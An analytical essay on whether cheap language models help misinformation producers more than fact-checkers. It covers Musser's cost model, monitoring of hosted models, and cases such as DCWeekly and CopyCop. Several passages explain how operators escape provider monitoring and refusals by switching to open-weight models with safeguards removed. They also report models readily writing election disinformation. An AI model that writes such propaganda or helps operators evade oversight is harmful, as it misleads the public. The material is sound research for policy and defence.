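# Cheap public access to language models: producing and checking misinformation

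## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that write and answer questions in ordinary language. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer them to the public as chatbots, often for free. People use these chatbots for much of what they once did with a word processor or a search engine, including writing false news and checking whether news is true.

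The usual argument about which of the two effects dominates has three premises:

1. Language models make false news cheaper to produce.
2. They make checking cheaper, and open it to people who never had a fact-checker.
3. The result for society depends on which of those changes is larger.

Few people dispute that language models make misinformation easier to produce. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, has said that social media made distribution free and that "generative AI takes the cost of generation to zero" (quoted in *Sword and Shield*, Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Zero is an exaggeration, since somebody still has to pick the story, review the draft and find an audience, but models do reduce the work, and not only for the article itself. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which models reword a claim to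 get past filters, translate it, tailor it to different audiences and write comments from invented people to go beneath it.

The premise about checking concerns a service that used to be scarce. No professional would have looked into a rumor in one family's group chat. A chatbot will answer a question about it in seconds, though the answer may be wrong.

The effects of cheaper production and easier checking are hard to compare because money saved on writing an article and minutes saved on checking one are in different units, and neither does any harm or good until somebody reads the article or asks for the check. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) nonetheless argue in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* that deceivers have the advantage. They can try many variations at a low marginal cost (the cost of producing one more item), while defenders have to pay for verification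 and lose users' trust each time they flag something true. This is a reason to expect production to outpace checking, but weaker evidence that it already has, since the review covers research from 2019 to 2024, much of it from before chatbots routinely searched the web.

### Models, searches and fact-checks

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a simple example of how a language model works. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word from all the words before it. Repeating that prediction a few hundred times produces an article. This training rewards likely text, which is often but not always true. Developers now add further training that uses people's ratings to steer the model toward helpful answers and away from harmful ones, so a chatbot may well refuse when someone openly asks for fake news.

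The value of that refusal depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor how people use it and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and use to run the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that nobody can recall the downloaded copies, that the developer does not by default see what people do with them, and that users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. They also warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, because safeguards on hosted models fail too. Open weights also have legitimate uses. For example, a newsroom can run a model on its own machines without sending confidential material to another company.

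A model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which stops at some date. With web retrieval, the system turns the user's question into searches and bases its answer on the pages it finds, usually with links. The answer can then cover yesterday's events, and a reader can check the evidence. But the answer also depends on those pages, and Wei and colleagues describe attacks in which someone plants false documents for a checking system to find.

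The chatbot is being compared with professional fact-checking articles, and those on Snopes, an American site founded in 1994, are a fair example. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) describes a Snopes fact-check as stating the claim clearly, giving a verdict (true, false, a mixture) and justifying it from primary sources, expert testimony and original reporting. A chatbot with web retrieval can do most of this quickly, except for the original reporting. An ordinary chatbot answer relies on what other people have already published, so it has least to offer on a story that no reporter has yet looked into.

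### What counts as misinformation, and as added harm

Researchers use "misinformation" in two senses. Wei and colleagues use it for any false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it. Xiong and colleagues collect definitions from other writers who limit it to falsehoods that people share without meaning harm. The broad sense suits the question of what the public ends up believing, because an honest mistake misleads a reader as much as a lie does. It also covers a case specific to chatbots, in which someone asks an honest question, gets a wrong answer and passes it on. "Disinformation" is narrower and means false or misleading claims that people spread with intent to deceive.

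Psychologists often measure discernment, the gap between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. They do this because counting only false beliefs would give the best score to someone who believes nothing. *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) draws on earlier experiments in which participants accepted about 60% of true news and 30% of fake news, a discernment of 30 percentage points. At these rates, people wrongly reject true stories at least as often as they wrongly accept fake ones.

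The harm must also be measured against a baseline. People published lies long before 2019, and a model adds no harm by writing a lie that someone would have written anyway. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the extra risk a technology creates beyond what people could already do with existing tools, such as web search. Their paper is about open-weight models, which they also compare with hosted ones, but the reasoning applies to language models in general.

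They break the assessment into six steps. Applied to false news, an analyst would:

- name the threat, including who is behind it and with what resources (say, a government agency running fake local newspapers);
- establish how much of this went on before the models;
- describe the defenses that already existed, such as platforms removing fake accounts;
- show what the models add on top of that;
- ask how easily defenses can adapt, including by using models themselves;
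- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven published studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found six incomplete. The one on disinformation, a 2023 cost analysis by Musser, gave no account of existing defenses and no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot on its own show that open models have made society less safe. Propaganda could become cheaper to write without having any more effect.

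The framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks, as its designers acknowledge. Checking appears only in the fifth step, as a defense against the threat. But a chatbot that helps people sort true from false is also useful against human lies. That benefit should be measured against the same strict baseline, which is what the person would have done otherwise. They might have used a search engine, visited Snopes or, very often, done nothing.

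### From GPT-2 to chatbots that search

The worry that language models would make misinformation cheaper to produce dates back to at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version. OpenAI named misleading news articles, online impersonation and automated spam among the possible abuses, and wrote that such technologies were lowering the cost of disinformation campaigns. GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it sometimes described fires burning under water. Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic specialists in language processing mostly disliked the decision to withhold the full model, and that some said the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking media attention.

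OpenAI then published GPT-2 in stages, as described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November, nine months after the announcement. Between releases, Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums where people had organized disinformation before. They found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and no sign that anyone had acted on it. With the last release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged at the time that monitoring forums is a decent way to detect amateurs but works poorly for governments.

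In May 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) took a rival view of release, arguing that keeping strong generators private would leave the public with little protection. The researchers built a model called Grover that could write a whole news article from a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, human raters found the new versions more trustworthy than the originals (2.42 against 2.19 on a scale up to 3). The researchers also trained Grover to detect machine-written articles, using 5,000 of its own as examples. It classified 92% of articles correctly, against 73% for the best other detector, and they concluded that Grover was the best defense against its own articles.

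"Defending Against Neural Fake News" gives the earliest clear version of the claim that one technology can both produce misinformation and detect it, but doesn't quite establish it. Its detector distinguished machine writing from human writing without checking whether the article was true. It used the statistical traces left by generators like Grover, which avoid very unlikely words. A near-copy of the same model is best placed to detect where that cut-off falls. Zellers and colleagues noted in their closing pages that their detectors relied on such patterns rather than on evidence.

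In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether Grover's detector could tell true text from false. They retrained it on news articles to which a model had added one short statement, either true or false, and it classified 71% correctly. Then they took genuine articles and reversed a few statements by adding or deleting the word "not". With two such changes in an article, the detector was right 53% of the time, little better than chance. People were fooled as well, but access to outside sources helped them. So a model that writes fake news well is good at detecting its own prose style, but that is much less useful now that honest people also write with these models.

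Later researchers stopped trying to identify who wrote a text and asked models directly whether it was true. Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues (2023) used the phrase "dual role" in the subtitle of *Fighting Fire with Fire*. They tested GPT-3.5, which distinguished true items from false ones with 68–72% accuracy without searching the web. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs*, called the models a double-edged sword and divided the field into two questions, how to use LLMs against misinformation and how to fight the misinformation LLMs write.

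Fewer studies examine both roles together, producing misinformation and checking it. Lim and colleagues had 25 people play a forum game in groups of five, each with one secret deceiver, one moderator and three ordinary users, all with access to a chatbot. Players on both sides used the chatbot for writing and checking, and also for advice on tactics, which the researchers had not seen emphasized in earlier work. Five small groups are too few to show which side benefits more. Wei and colleagues have since added a third role, the model as victim, which describes checking systems that attackers mislead.

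Two things have changed since this literature began. Checking tools can now retrieve outside evidence from the web, which Grover's detector lacked, and the public now uses language models, whereas GPT-2 was a tool for people who could run code. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, found that weekly use of generative AI across six countries rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. Weekly use of chatbots for news is lower, at 10% worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, as quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Press Gazette notes that the figure is not rising in Britain or the United States. The Decoder reports from the same survey that only 4% of respondents always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% understates clicking among people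 who use chatbots for news, because it also counts respondents who never do. Of the chatbot users who do click, 44% do it to verify facts.

### Four things "dominates" could mean

The claim that language models' help in producing misinformation outweighs their help in checking it could mean several things. It could mean that more false items are published than would have been without the models. It could mean that people see more false items, which is a different claim because most online content has few readers. It could also mean that people hold more false beliefs, or that they have stopped trusting accurate news.

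According to *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara argues that once fakes are everywhere and checking costs far more than faking, it is rational to discount all digital evidence, including genuine evidence. The argument assumes that checking will stay expensive, which the optimists deny. The Reuters Institute (2026) reports that trust in news has fallen to its lowest level since measurement began in 2015, but such a general decline has many possible causes and does not show that language models are responsible.

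A made-up example shows that the four need not rise or fall together. It uses the baseline from Acerbi and colleagues, in which 5% of the news people see is false and they accept 60% of true items and 30% of false ones. Imagine a town whose residents see 10,000 news items in a week, 500 of them false. After language models arrive, the number of false articles published doubles, but few people see most of the new ones, so residents see only 50 more false items. Some residents begin to check stories with a chatbot, and acceptance of false items drops to 24%. Talk of fakes also makes everyone a little warier, and acceptance of true items drops to 57%.

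| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False articles published | 100 | 200 |
| False items seen | 500 | 550 |
| False items believed | 150 | 132 |
| True items believed (of 9,500 seen) | 5,700 | 5,415 |

Production comes out ahead on the first two rows, and checking on false beliefs. Discernment also improves, from 30 points to 33. But people in the town believe 285 fewer true things and 18 fewer false ones. Their score on the measure that Acerbi and colleagues use (true items accepted minus false items accepted, per hundred seen) falls from 55.5 to about 52.6.

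The imbalance arises because false news is rare in the baseline. Acerbi and colleagues report that eliminating belief in false items would raise their score about as much as getting people to accept one percentage point more of the true ones. Their own starting figures put the break-even nearer 1.6 points, but this hardly changes the conclusion. The 5% in their baseline comes from studies in the United States and Europe that count visits to unreliable outlets, so it misses group chats and memes and may not hold in poorer countries. The score also treats every item as equally important, though one false claim about a medicine could do more damage than a hundred about celebrities. They reply that a true item could counter any false one and would then be worth just as much, which is right if someone has published the true item and the reader comes across it.

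## The cost of producing false news with and without a language model

How much money a language model saves depends mostly on how much human work its drafts still need. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates that work for a propaganda operation that publishes short social media posts. The analysis covers only the cost of writing the text, comparing hired writers with a language model whose drafts a person checks. Kapoor and colleagues faulted it as a risk assessment. Musser calls it a first attempt, and several of its inputs are guesses within wide ranges.

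### Hired writers

A writer who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour costs w/L per post. Propaganda agencies don't publish their payrolls, so Musser took both numbers from press reports on Russian operations. The Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" behind many fake American accounts in 2016, advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015 at the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. In 2022 a reporter for the Russian news outlet Fontanka was offered a job at a similar organization, Cyber Front Z, for $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. The quota there was 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. According to an older report, the Agency's Twitter staff wrote only five or six tweets an hour.

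That leaves a wage anywhere from $1.41 to $9.53 and an output anywhere from 5 to 25 posts an hour. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. The cheapest possible post costs 6 cents, the dearest $1.91, and the average is $0.44. (Dividing the middle wage by the middle output gives only 36 cents. The average is higher because slow writers are so expensive per post.)

### A language model and a reviewer

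In the second arrangement a language model writes the drafts, and a person reads each one and then posts it, touches it up or throws it away. This adds three quantities:

- α is how many drafts a person can generate and review in the time it takes to write one post from scratch.
- IC is the computing cost of one draft.
- p is the usable-output rate, the share of drafts the operator can publish as they are or after a light edit.

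Each draft costs w/(αL) in the reviewer's time plus IC in computing. Because only a share p of the drafts is usable, each published post takes 1/p drafts on average:

cost per usable post = (w/(αL) + IC) / p

The average writer's cost is $0.44 per post. If reviewing a draft is five times faster than writing one (α = 5), the reviewer's time costs 8.8 cents per draft. Computing adds an assumed one cent, for a total of 9.8 cents. If three in four drafts are usable (p = 0.75), the cost per usable post is 9.8 / 0.75, or about 13 cents, which is 70% less than the writer's cost.

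Over ten million posts, that is about $3.1 million. Musser's average across all the sampled values is $3 million, with a 95% range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some governments have produced that many posts. From the data Twitter released on operations it had removed by the end of 2021, Musser estimates about 17 million tweets each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia, though many of the Saudi ones were automated posts of verses from the Quran.

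How bad can the language model be before hiring writers is cheaper? Setting the two costs equal and solving for p gives the break-even rate:

p = 1/α + IC × L/w

The first term, 1/α, matters most. If a person can review five drafts in the time it takes to write one post, one usable draft in five is enough to cover the reviewer's time. The second term is the cost of computing, which raises the break-even rate in the example from 0.20 to about 0.22. Musser let α range from 2 to 10. Over that range, 1/α averages 0.20 and the computing term about 0.04, which add up to the headline figure of roughly 0.25. The 95% range is 0.12 to 0.51, and nearly all of that spread comes from α.

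The evidence for α is thin. It comes from studies of programmers who used AI suggestions, and checking a line of code is a different job from checking a fake comment about a war. In one study, programmers accepted 25% of the suggestions and worked 6% faster overall, which implies an α of about 4.3. Raising one parameter can also lower the other. A patient editor rescues more drafts, which raises p, but gets through fewer of them, which lowers α.

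The wage has almost no effect on the break-even condition, since reviewers and writers earn the same. The condition therefore also applies to unpaid people who spend only their own time. Someone who can write 15 posts an hour unaided could publish about 56 an hour with the language model in the example. The higher output helps an operator with many accounts to fill, but makes little difference to someone spreading a single rumor from a single account.

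### Token prices in 2026

Providers charge developers by the token, which is often a word or part of one. Musser assumed 40 tokens per post, and in 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens written by GPT-4, then its largest model. In November 2026 OpenAI charged $40 per million for its best general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a standard price of 50 cents for the small GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the product page for a small model sold for high-volume work, also lists 50 cents. In early September 2026, *Models & Pricing*, the price list of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gave a price of 66 cents for V4 Flash outside peak hours. Days later, DeepSeek (2026) announced lower prices with the successor model, V4.1 Flash.

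The table applies these prices to the example, with α = 5 and p = 0.75 throughout.

| Language model | Price per million output tokens | Computing cost of a 40-token draft | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $60 | $0.0024 | $0.121 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | $40 | $0.0016 | $0.119 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) | $0.66 | $0.00003 | $0.117 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | $0.50 | $0.00002 | $0.117 |

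Providers also charge for the prompt. A 500-token prompt adds 0.4 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.005 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5.

The small models of 2026 cost 120 times less per token than GPT-4 did, but a usable post costs only about 3% less, because nearly all the money now goes to the reviewer. Even if computing were free, a usable post would cost 11.7 cents, and Musser's average break-even rate would fall only from about 0.25 to 0.20. More reliable drafts would lower the cost somewhat more. If every draft were usable, a post would cost 8.8 cents, the price of having someone read it, and that can't fall unless people read faster.

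### Removing the reviewer

Without a reviewer, each new post costs only the computing. Ten million posts would cost $4.4 million from hired writers, about $1.2 million from a cheap language model with a reviewer, and roughly $700 from Claude Haiku 5.5 alone, including 500-token prompts. Setup costs matter little at these rates. An operator recovers a fixed setup cost FC after FC/(w/L − IC) posts, which Musser puts at 2.33 posts per dollar of setup cost. Even $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, would be recovered after 10.7 million posts.

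Without a human reviewer, the bad drafts get posted too. In April 2023 an observer found networks of Twitter accounts posting ChatGPT's standard message declining a request, so anyone who read the posts could tell where they came from. Musser thought most operators at the time would keep a human reviewer, except when they wanted to drown out a subject and the quality of any one post didn't matter.

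Whether to drop the reviewer depends on H, the average loss when a bad post goes out, for example because a platform closes the account. Ignoring computing costs, review is worth paying for when H exceeds the reviewer's cost per draft divided by the share of bad drafts, or w/(αL) / (1 − p). With the figures above, that threshold is 8.8 cents divided by 0.25, or 35 cents. If 99% of drafts were usable, it would be $8.80. Better language models therefore save a few cents a post by wasting less of the reviewer's time, and at some point they make the reviewer not worth hiring, which removes nearly the whole cost.

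### Monitoring, and the open-weight alternative

An operator who uses a hosted model also risks losing the account. Musser assumes that each draft has a probability λ of leading the provider to detect the operation, and that each detection carries a penalty P, the cost of resuming the operation. Musser sets P at half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average, but admits this may be generous. Detections occur at random, and a discarded draft is as likely to cause one as a published draft. The expected number of detections in a campaign of n usable posts is therefore λn/p, where p is the share of drafts that are usable.

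An open-weight model avoids that risk, but it may be less reliable and takes some money to set up. Writing p₁ for the usable-output rate of the hosted model and p₂ for that of the open-weight one, the operator can choose among three costs:

| Method | Cost of n usable posts |
|---|---|
| Hired writers | nw/L |
| Hosted model and reviewer | (n/p₁) × (w/(αL) + IC + Pλ) |
| Open-weight model and reviewer | (n/p₂) × (w/(αL) + IC) + FC |

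Musser assumes the operator picks the cheapest. The rest of the analysis comes from setting two of these costs equal.

Suppose first that no usable open-weight model exists, so the only alternative to the hosted model is to hire writers. The operator gives up on the hosted model once the detection rate reaches

λ = (wp₁/L − w/(αL) − IC) / P

With the one-cent computing cost from the first example, this works out at 3.4%, or one detection in about 30 drafts. Musser's own average is 4%, with a 95% range from 0.9% to 12%. Below about 0.1%, monitoring costs the operator almost nothing. Between those rates, it adds a real expense. At 1%, for instance, the usable post in the example costs 22 cents instead of 13.

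Now let the operator download an open-weight model. Leaving setup costs aside, the hosted one is the cheaper choice only while

Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

The left side is the expected cost of detection per draft. The right side is the cost of producing and reviewing a draft, multiplied by the hosted model's percentage advantage in reliability. If the open-weight model is 90% as reliable (67.5% of its drafts are usable, against 75% of the hosted model's), that advantage is 11% and the right side is 1.1 cents. The operator switches to the open-weight model once λ exceeds 0.16%, or one detection in about 630 drafts.

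Access to an open-weight model also lowers the maximum cost that monitoring can impose on an operator using a hosted model. If hired writers are the only alternative, an operator publishing ten million posts would accept up to $3.1 million in detection costs before leaving the hosted model. If an open-weight model is available, that limit falls to about $145,000. Musser's sampled results show the same drop, from between $1 million and $3.5 million to under $250,000.

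A penalty can't cost an operator more than switching from the hosted model to an open-weight one. Past that point, a provider that detects twice as many operations only moves them to a downloaded copy. If the two models are equally reliable, the right side of the inequality is zero, and any detection makes the open-weight model cheaper. The same limit applies when a hosted model refuses to write false news. The refusals lower p₁, but an operator with a good enough open-weight model loses only the difference between the two.

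The cost of setting up an open-weight model restores some of the effect of a provider's monitoring. Musser assumes that adapting an open-weight model to match a hosted one costs $600. If both models have reliability p, the spending pays off after p × FC/(Pλ) posts. At a detection rate of 0.1%, Musser puts the crossover at roughly 130,000 posts, with a 95% range from 38,000 to 420,000. Monitoring therefore has the most effect on small campaigns, which produce too few posts to justify the setup cost. Hardly anyone has a reason to train a language model from scratch for propaganda. Compared with the $600 alternative, a $4.6 million training run pays off only above about 410 million posts. One estimate puts the Chinese government's entire output at 448 million comments a year, written by many separate offices.

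The setup gets easier as open-weight models improve. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, the open-weight V4.1 Flash rivals one of Anthropic's larger models on coding but does worse on hard reasoning. Writing a 40-token post about a politician's yacht takes very little hard reasoning, so for this purpose p₂ is probably much closer to p₁ than general rankings of language models suggest.

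This assumes that propagandists look for the cheapest option. Musser doubts that they always do, and points out that Russian operations made little use of faked video for years after the technology existed. A group that loses its account may give up on language models, in which case monitoring is more effective than the inequality implies.

### Testing the usable-output rate

The argument depends on whether p exceeds a quarter, but Musser never measured p. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (PLOS ONE, 2025). They tested 13 language models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama 3 (April 2024), on 2,200 requests that together make up a disinformation campaign in Britain. The requests asked for the opening of a news article, a profile for a fake account,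 a post reacting to the news, and a reply agreeing with the post. Half concerned false voting information, such as a changed polling date in one of 50 towns, and half false claims about 50 members of Parliament.

The researchers made their requests plainly and didn't try to get around refusals. Another language model sorted the answers into those that complied, refused, dodged the request or made no sense. On 100 answers that the researchers also labeled by hand, its labels were 96% accurate for refusals and 86% for the rest. Only three of the 13 models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) refused more than 10% of any set of requests. The models that refused the malicious requests also refused some of 50 harmless questions about the election.

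Part of the explanation is that the requests look ordinary. A post complaining that the polling date has moved is innocent if the date has in fact moved. Williams and colleagues don't argue that language models should refuse such requests. They expect providers to have more success looking for patterns across many requests than judging each one alone.

An answer that complies may still be useless to a propagandist, so the researchers also tested whether the text passed as human. In three experiments, 2,340 British participants (780 per experiment) each saw the output of one language model. At each of the four stages, they read 15 items from the model mixed with 15 written by people, and marked each as human or AI. For nine of the 13 models, participants took the AI text for human more than half the time. They judged Llama 3's text to be human 62% of the time and Gemini 1.0 Pro's 59%, in both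 cases more often than the human-written text shown alongside it. The average across models was lowest for the false polling date, at 44%, compared with 53% for left-wing complaints about a member of Parliament.

These percentages don't measure how much of the output is usable. A human-sounding post can be unusable because it puts the polling station in the wrong town. A slightly mechanical one can still work, since people scrolling through a feed aren't looking for machine text as the participants were. The human items also came from fellow researchers rather than professional propagandists. Still, on Musser's average figures, hired writers would become cheaper only if an operator had to discard three in four of the model's drafts, and the newer models' results don't suggest a failure rate near that. Older studies also found failure rates well below that level. In one cited by Williams and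 colleagues, GPT-3 satisfied 80 of 102 requests for false tweets, and in another cited by Musser, 16 of 18 GPT-3 propaganda articles made the intended argument.

In the experiments, several small open-weight models that run on a personal computer, including Mistral and Phi-2, passed as human about as often as the hosted models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If they were also about as reliable, the right side of Musser's inequality was already close to zero for this kind of text in 2024.

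Williams and colleagues also compare costs for news articles. A Chinese content service charges about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten a day cost $4,500 a month. The same volume costs $0.30 with the hosted Gemini or $9 with Llama 3 on a rented machine. Gemini's cost is 15,000 times lower, but that excludes the cost of a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer on Musser's middle wage of $5.47 an hour spends five minutes on each draft, and three in four drafts are usable. Producing 300 articles then takes 400 drafts and about 33 hours of reading, which costs $182. The saving is still about 25-fold, and almost all of the remaining cost is again wages.

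### DCWeekly before and after

A Russian operation that changed its methods partway through provided something closer to a field test. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that the site was part of a campaign to spread pro-Kremlin stories. Before then, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had downloaded nearly everything the site had published, and they analyzed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

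Until September 20 of that year, the site copied articles almost word for word and replaced the source's name with its own. Most came from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day on, it published reworded versions of stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is unusually certain because one of the first new articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

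Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues compared it with the busier part of the earlier period, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the effect. They can't rule out that something else, such as the staff or the budget, changed at the same time, and they had no information on what the operation spent.

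The researchers ran a survey to check whether the articles had become worse as output rose. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults, who rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement above the baseline. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility were nearly the same, differing by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten articles per period on one subject is a small sample, but the survey would probably have detected a large drop in quality.

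The range of subjects seems to have widened too. Wack and colleagues used software that estimates the mix of topics in each article, and their measure of variety rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is an increase of 55%, though they call it almost twice as much, and it describes how many topics a typical article mixes rather than how many the site covers. The change in sources is better evidence. Fox News does not write with the slant the operators wanted, and some of the Russian material needed translating. A language model could add the slant or translate the text while rewording the story.

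DCWeekly doesn't fit Musser's comparison very well, because its language model replaced copying and pasting rather than writers, and copying already cost next to nothing per article. In that case Musser expects better quality and little or no saving, and DCWeekly's gains were largely in quality. Search engines could no longer match its text to the source, the articles had the slant it wanted, and it could use outlets it couldn't have used before. It published 2.4 times as many articles, but its falsehoods didn't grow in proportion, because most of the extra articles were filler that made the site look like a working newsroom. The stories that mattered to the operation were a dozen or so elaborate inventions, including one about yachts supposedly bought by Ukraine's president.

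The site's mistakes suggest that nobody was reading the drafts closely. Some articles ended with the language model's note that it had taken a cynical tone toward NATO, or had favored Republicans as instructed. Others included a score for the source story's importance, so the operators had apparently also used the model to help select stories. These mistakes later helped the researchers reconstruct how the site worked, which is the kind of loss that H stands for in the calculation above. The loss doesn't seem to have been severe, since similar sites appeared within months.

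The later sites belong to a network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, CopyCop had strong technical links to DCWeekly and published more than 19,000 articles a month. Reading a month's articles at five minutes each would take about ten people working full time. Recorded Future (2024) noted that DCWeekly's reported owner has denied that the new sites were a Russian operation.

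DCWeekly had used a hosted model, but by September 2025 the network had probably moved to open weights. Recorded Future (2025) identified two versions of Llama 3, with their safeguards removed and running on the operators' own machines, as the likely source of its articles. Musser's inequality predicts this move, although the operators' reasons are unknown. They also used the 8-billion-parameter size, a small model that was more than a year old by then. Evidently they didn't need the best text available, which makes it harder for providers of better hosted models to influence them.

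### Costs outside the formula

Musser's formula covers only the cost of writing. An operation also needs accounts that look real and somewhere to publish. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content. If writing takes up a fifth of an operation's budget, using a language model with a reviewer to cut the writing cost by 70% saves 14% of the total. Full automation can save at most 20%, however cheap tokens become.

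The number of accounts also limits how much an operator can publish. In the example, the same writing budget pays for 3.4 times as many posts as before, but a fake account that suddenly posts 3.4 times as often may attract the platform's attention, and opening more accounts costs money. The formula takes the number of posts as given, so it can't be used to estimate how many more an operator would publish at the lower price. That would require a model of the whole information market.

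Distributing false news is a separate expense. CopyCop relies on social media influencers and other Russian networks to spread its stories, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*. The cost of writing a post doesn't depend on how many people read it, and the formula has no term for whether anyone reads or believes it.

Other omissions make the formula underestimate the value of a language model. Investigators have often spotted foreign operations by their repeated phrases and mistranslated idioms, and a language model makes few such mistakes. A person who can't write passable English has no w/L to compare with, because they could never have written the post without the model.

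Finally, some propaganda offices may have little interest in saving money. Musser speculates that a manager in a state bureaucracy that rewards departments for their size might prefer to keep the writers. Private firms that sell disinformation to governments, by contrast, pocket whatever they save on writers.

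## How much false news language models have added and what it has done

Making false articles easier to write helps a propagandist only if writing them was the obstacle. If the hard part was finding readers or convincing them, a propagandist can use a language model to produce many more false articles without changing public opinion much.

### How much there is

The widest count includes all text that AI has written or edited, whether true or false, so a product description that a shop owner tidied up with ChatGPT counts the same as an invented scandal. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four web pages open to automated crawlers contained such text, and that the share is rising faster each year. The researchers ran a detector over the pages and corrected for its errors, because the uncorrected detector found far too much AI text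 on pages from before commercial chatbots existed.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tracks what it calls "AI content farms", sites that churn out AI-generated, often inaccurate news to earn advertising money or spread propaganda (NewsGuard, 2026). Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, put the number at 3,006 in March 2026. According to The Decoder, the total had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year means an average of only about 125 new sites a month, so either growth has sped up sharply or NewsGuard has become better at finding the sites. NewsGuard had just launched an automated detection system with Pangram Labs, so better detection may explain some of the increase.

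The price of writing helps explain why such sites multiply. Suppose a site earns $1 in advertising per thousand page views. An article bought from a content service for $15 needs 15,000 views to pay for itself. Claude Haiku 5.5 can write a 1,000-token article for 0.05 cents, which a single view covers, though hosting and promotion cost extra. A site can publish many times more articles without any rise in demand, so the number of sites is a poor measure of how many people read them.

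Studies of individual false claims avoid this problem, since at least one person noticed each claim. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analyzed 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. All carried a community note, a short correction that X displays under a post once users who usually disagree rate it helpful. The researchers used a language model to identify posts whose notes described them as AI-generated, and found 6,024, or 7.3%.

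That figure combines text, images and video, and most of the content is not text. Only 12.6% of the AI-generated posts had no image, video or animation attached, compared with 30.2% of the others. About 760 of the roughly 23,700 posts without media, or 3%, were therefore AI-generated, and some of those 760 only linked to a fake video elsewhere.

The true share of AI-written text is probably higher, because the 3% includes only what note writers recognized and thought worth mentioning. A user can spot a six-fingered hand in an AI-generated image, but has little chance of recognizing that ChatGPT wrote a paragraph, and can correct a false claim without knowing who wrote it.

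Professional fact-checkers report a larger AI share, again mostly outside text. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) collected fact-checks from organizations around the world and found that AI-generated images and videos featured in more than 25% of the claims by the last quarter of 2025. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and they are likely to pick striking fake videos. The number of fact-checks in the database also fell after early 2025, so the AI share could have risen partly because fact-checkers covered fewer other claims.

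Even a close look at a single item often doesn't establish whether AI played a part. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 articles in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, raised the possibility that it had. Full Fact was unequivocal in 33 of them, wrote "almost certainly" or similar in another 13, and used weaker language or didn't assess the question in the remaining 66.

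None of these counts measures how many of the false claims people would have made without AI. Someone who fakes a flood photograph with an image generator today might have reposted an old flood photograph ten years ago. If AI only replaces older methods, its share of misinformation can rise while the total stays the same.

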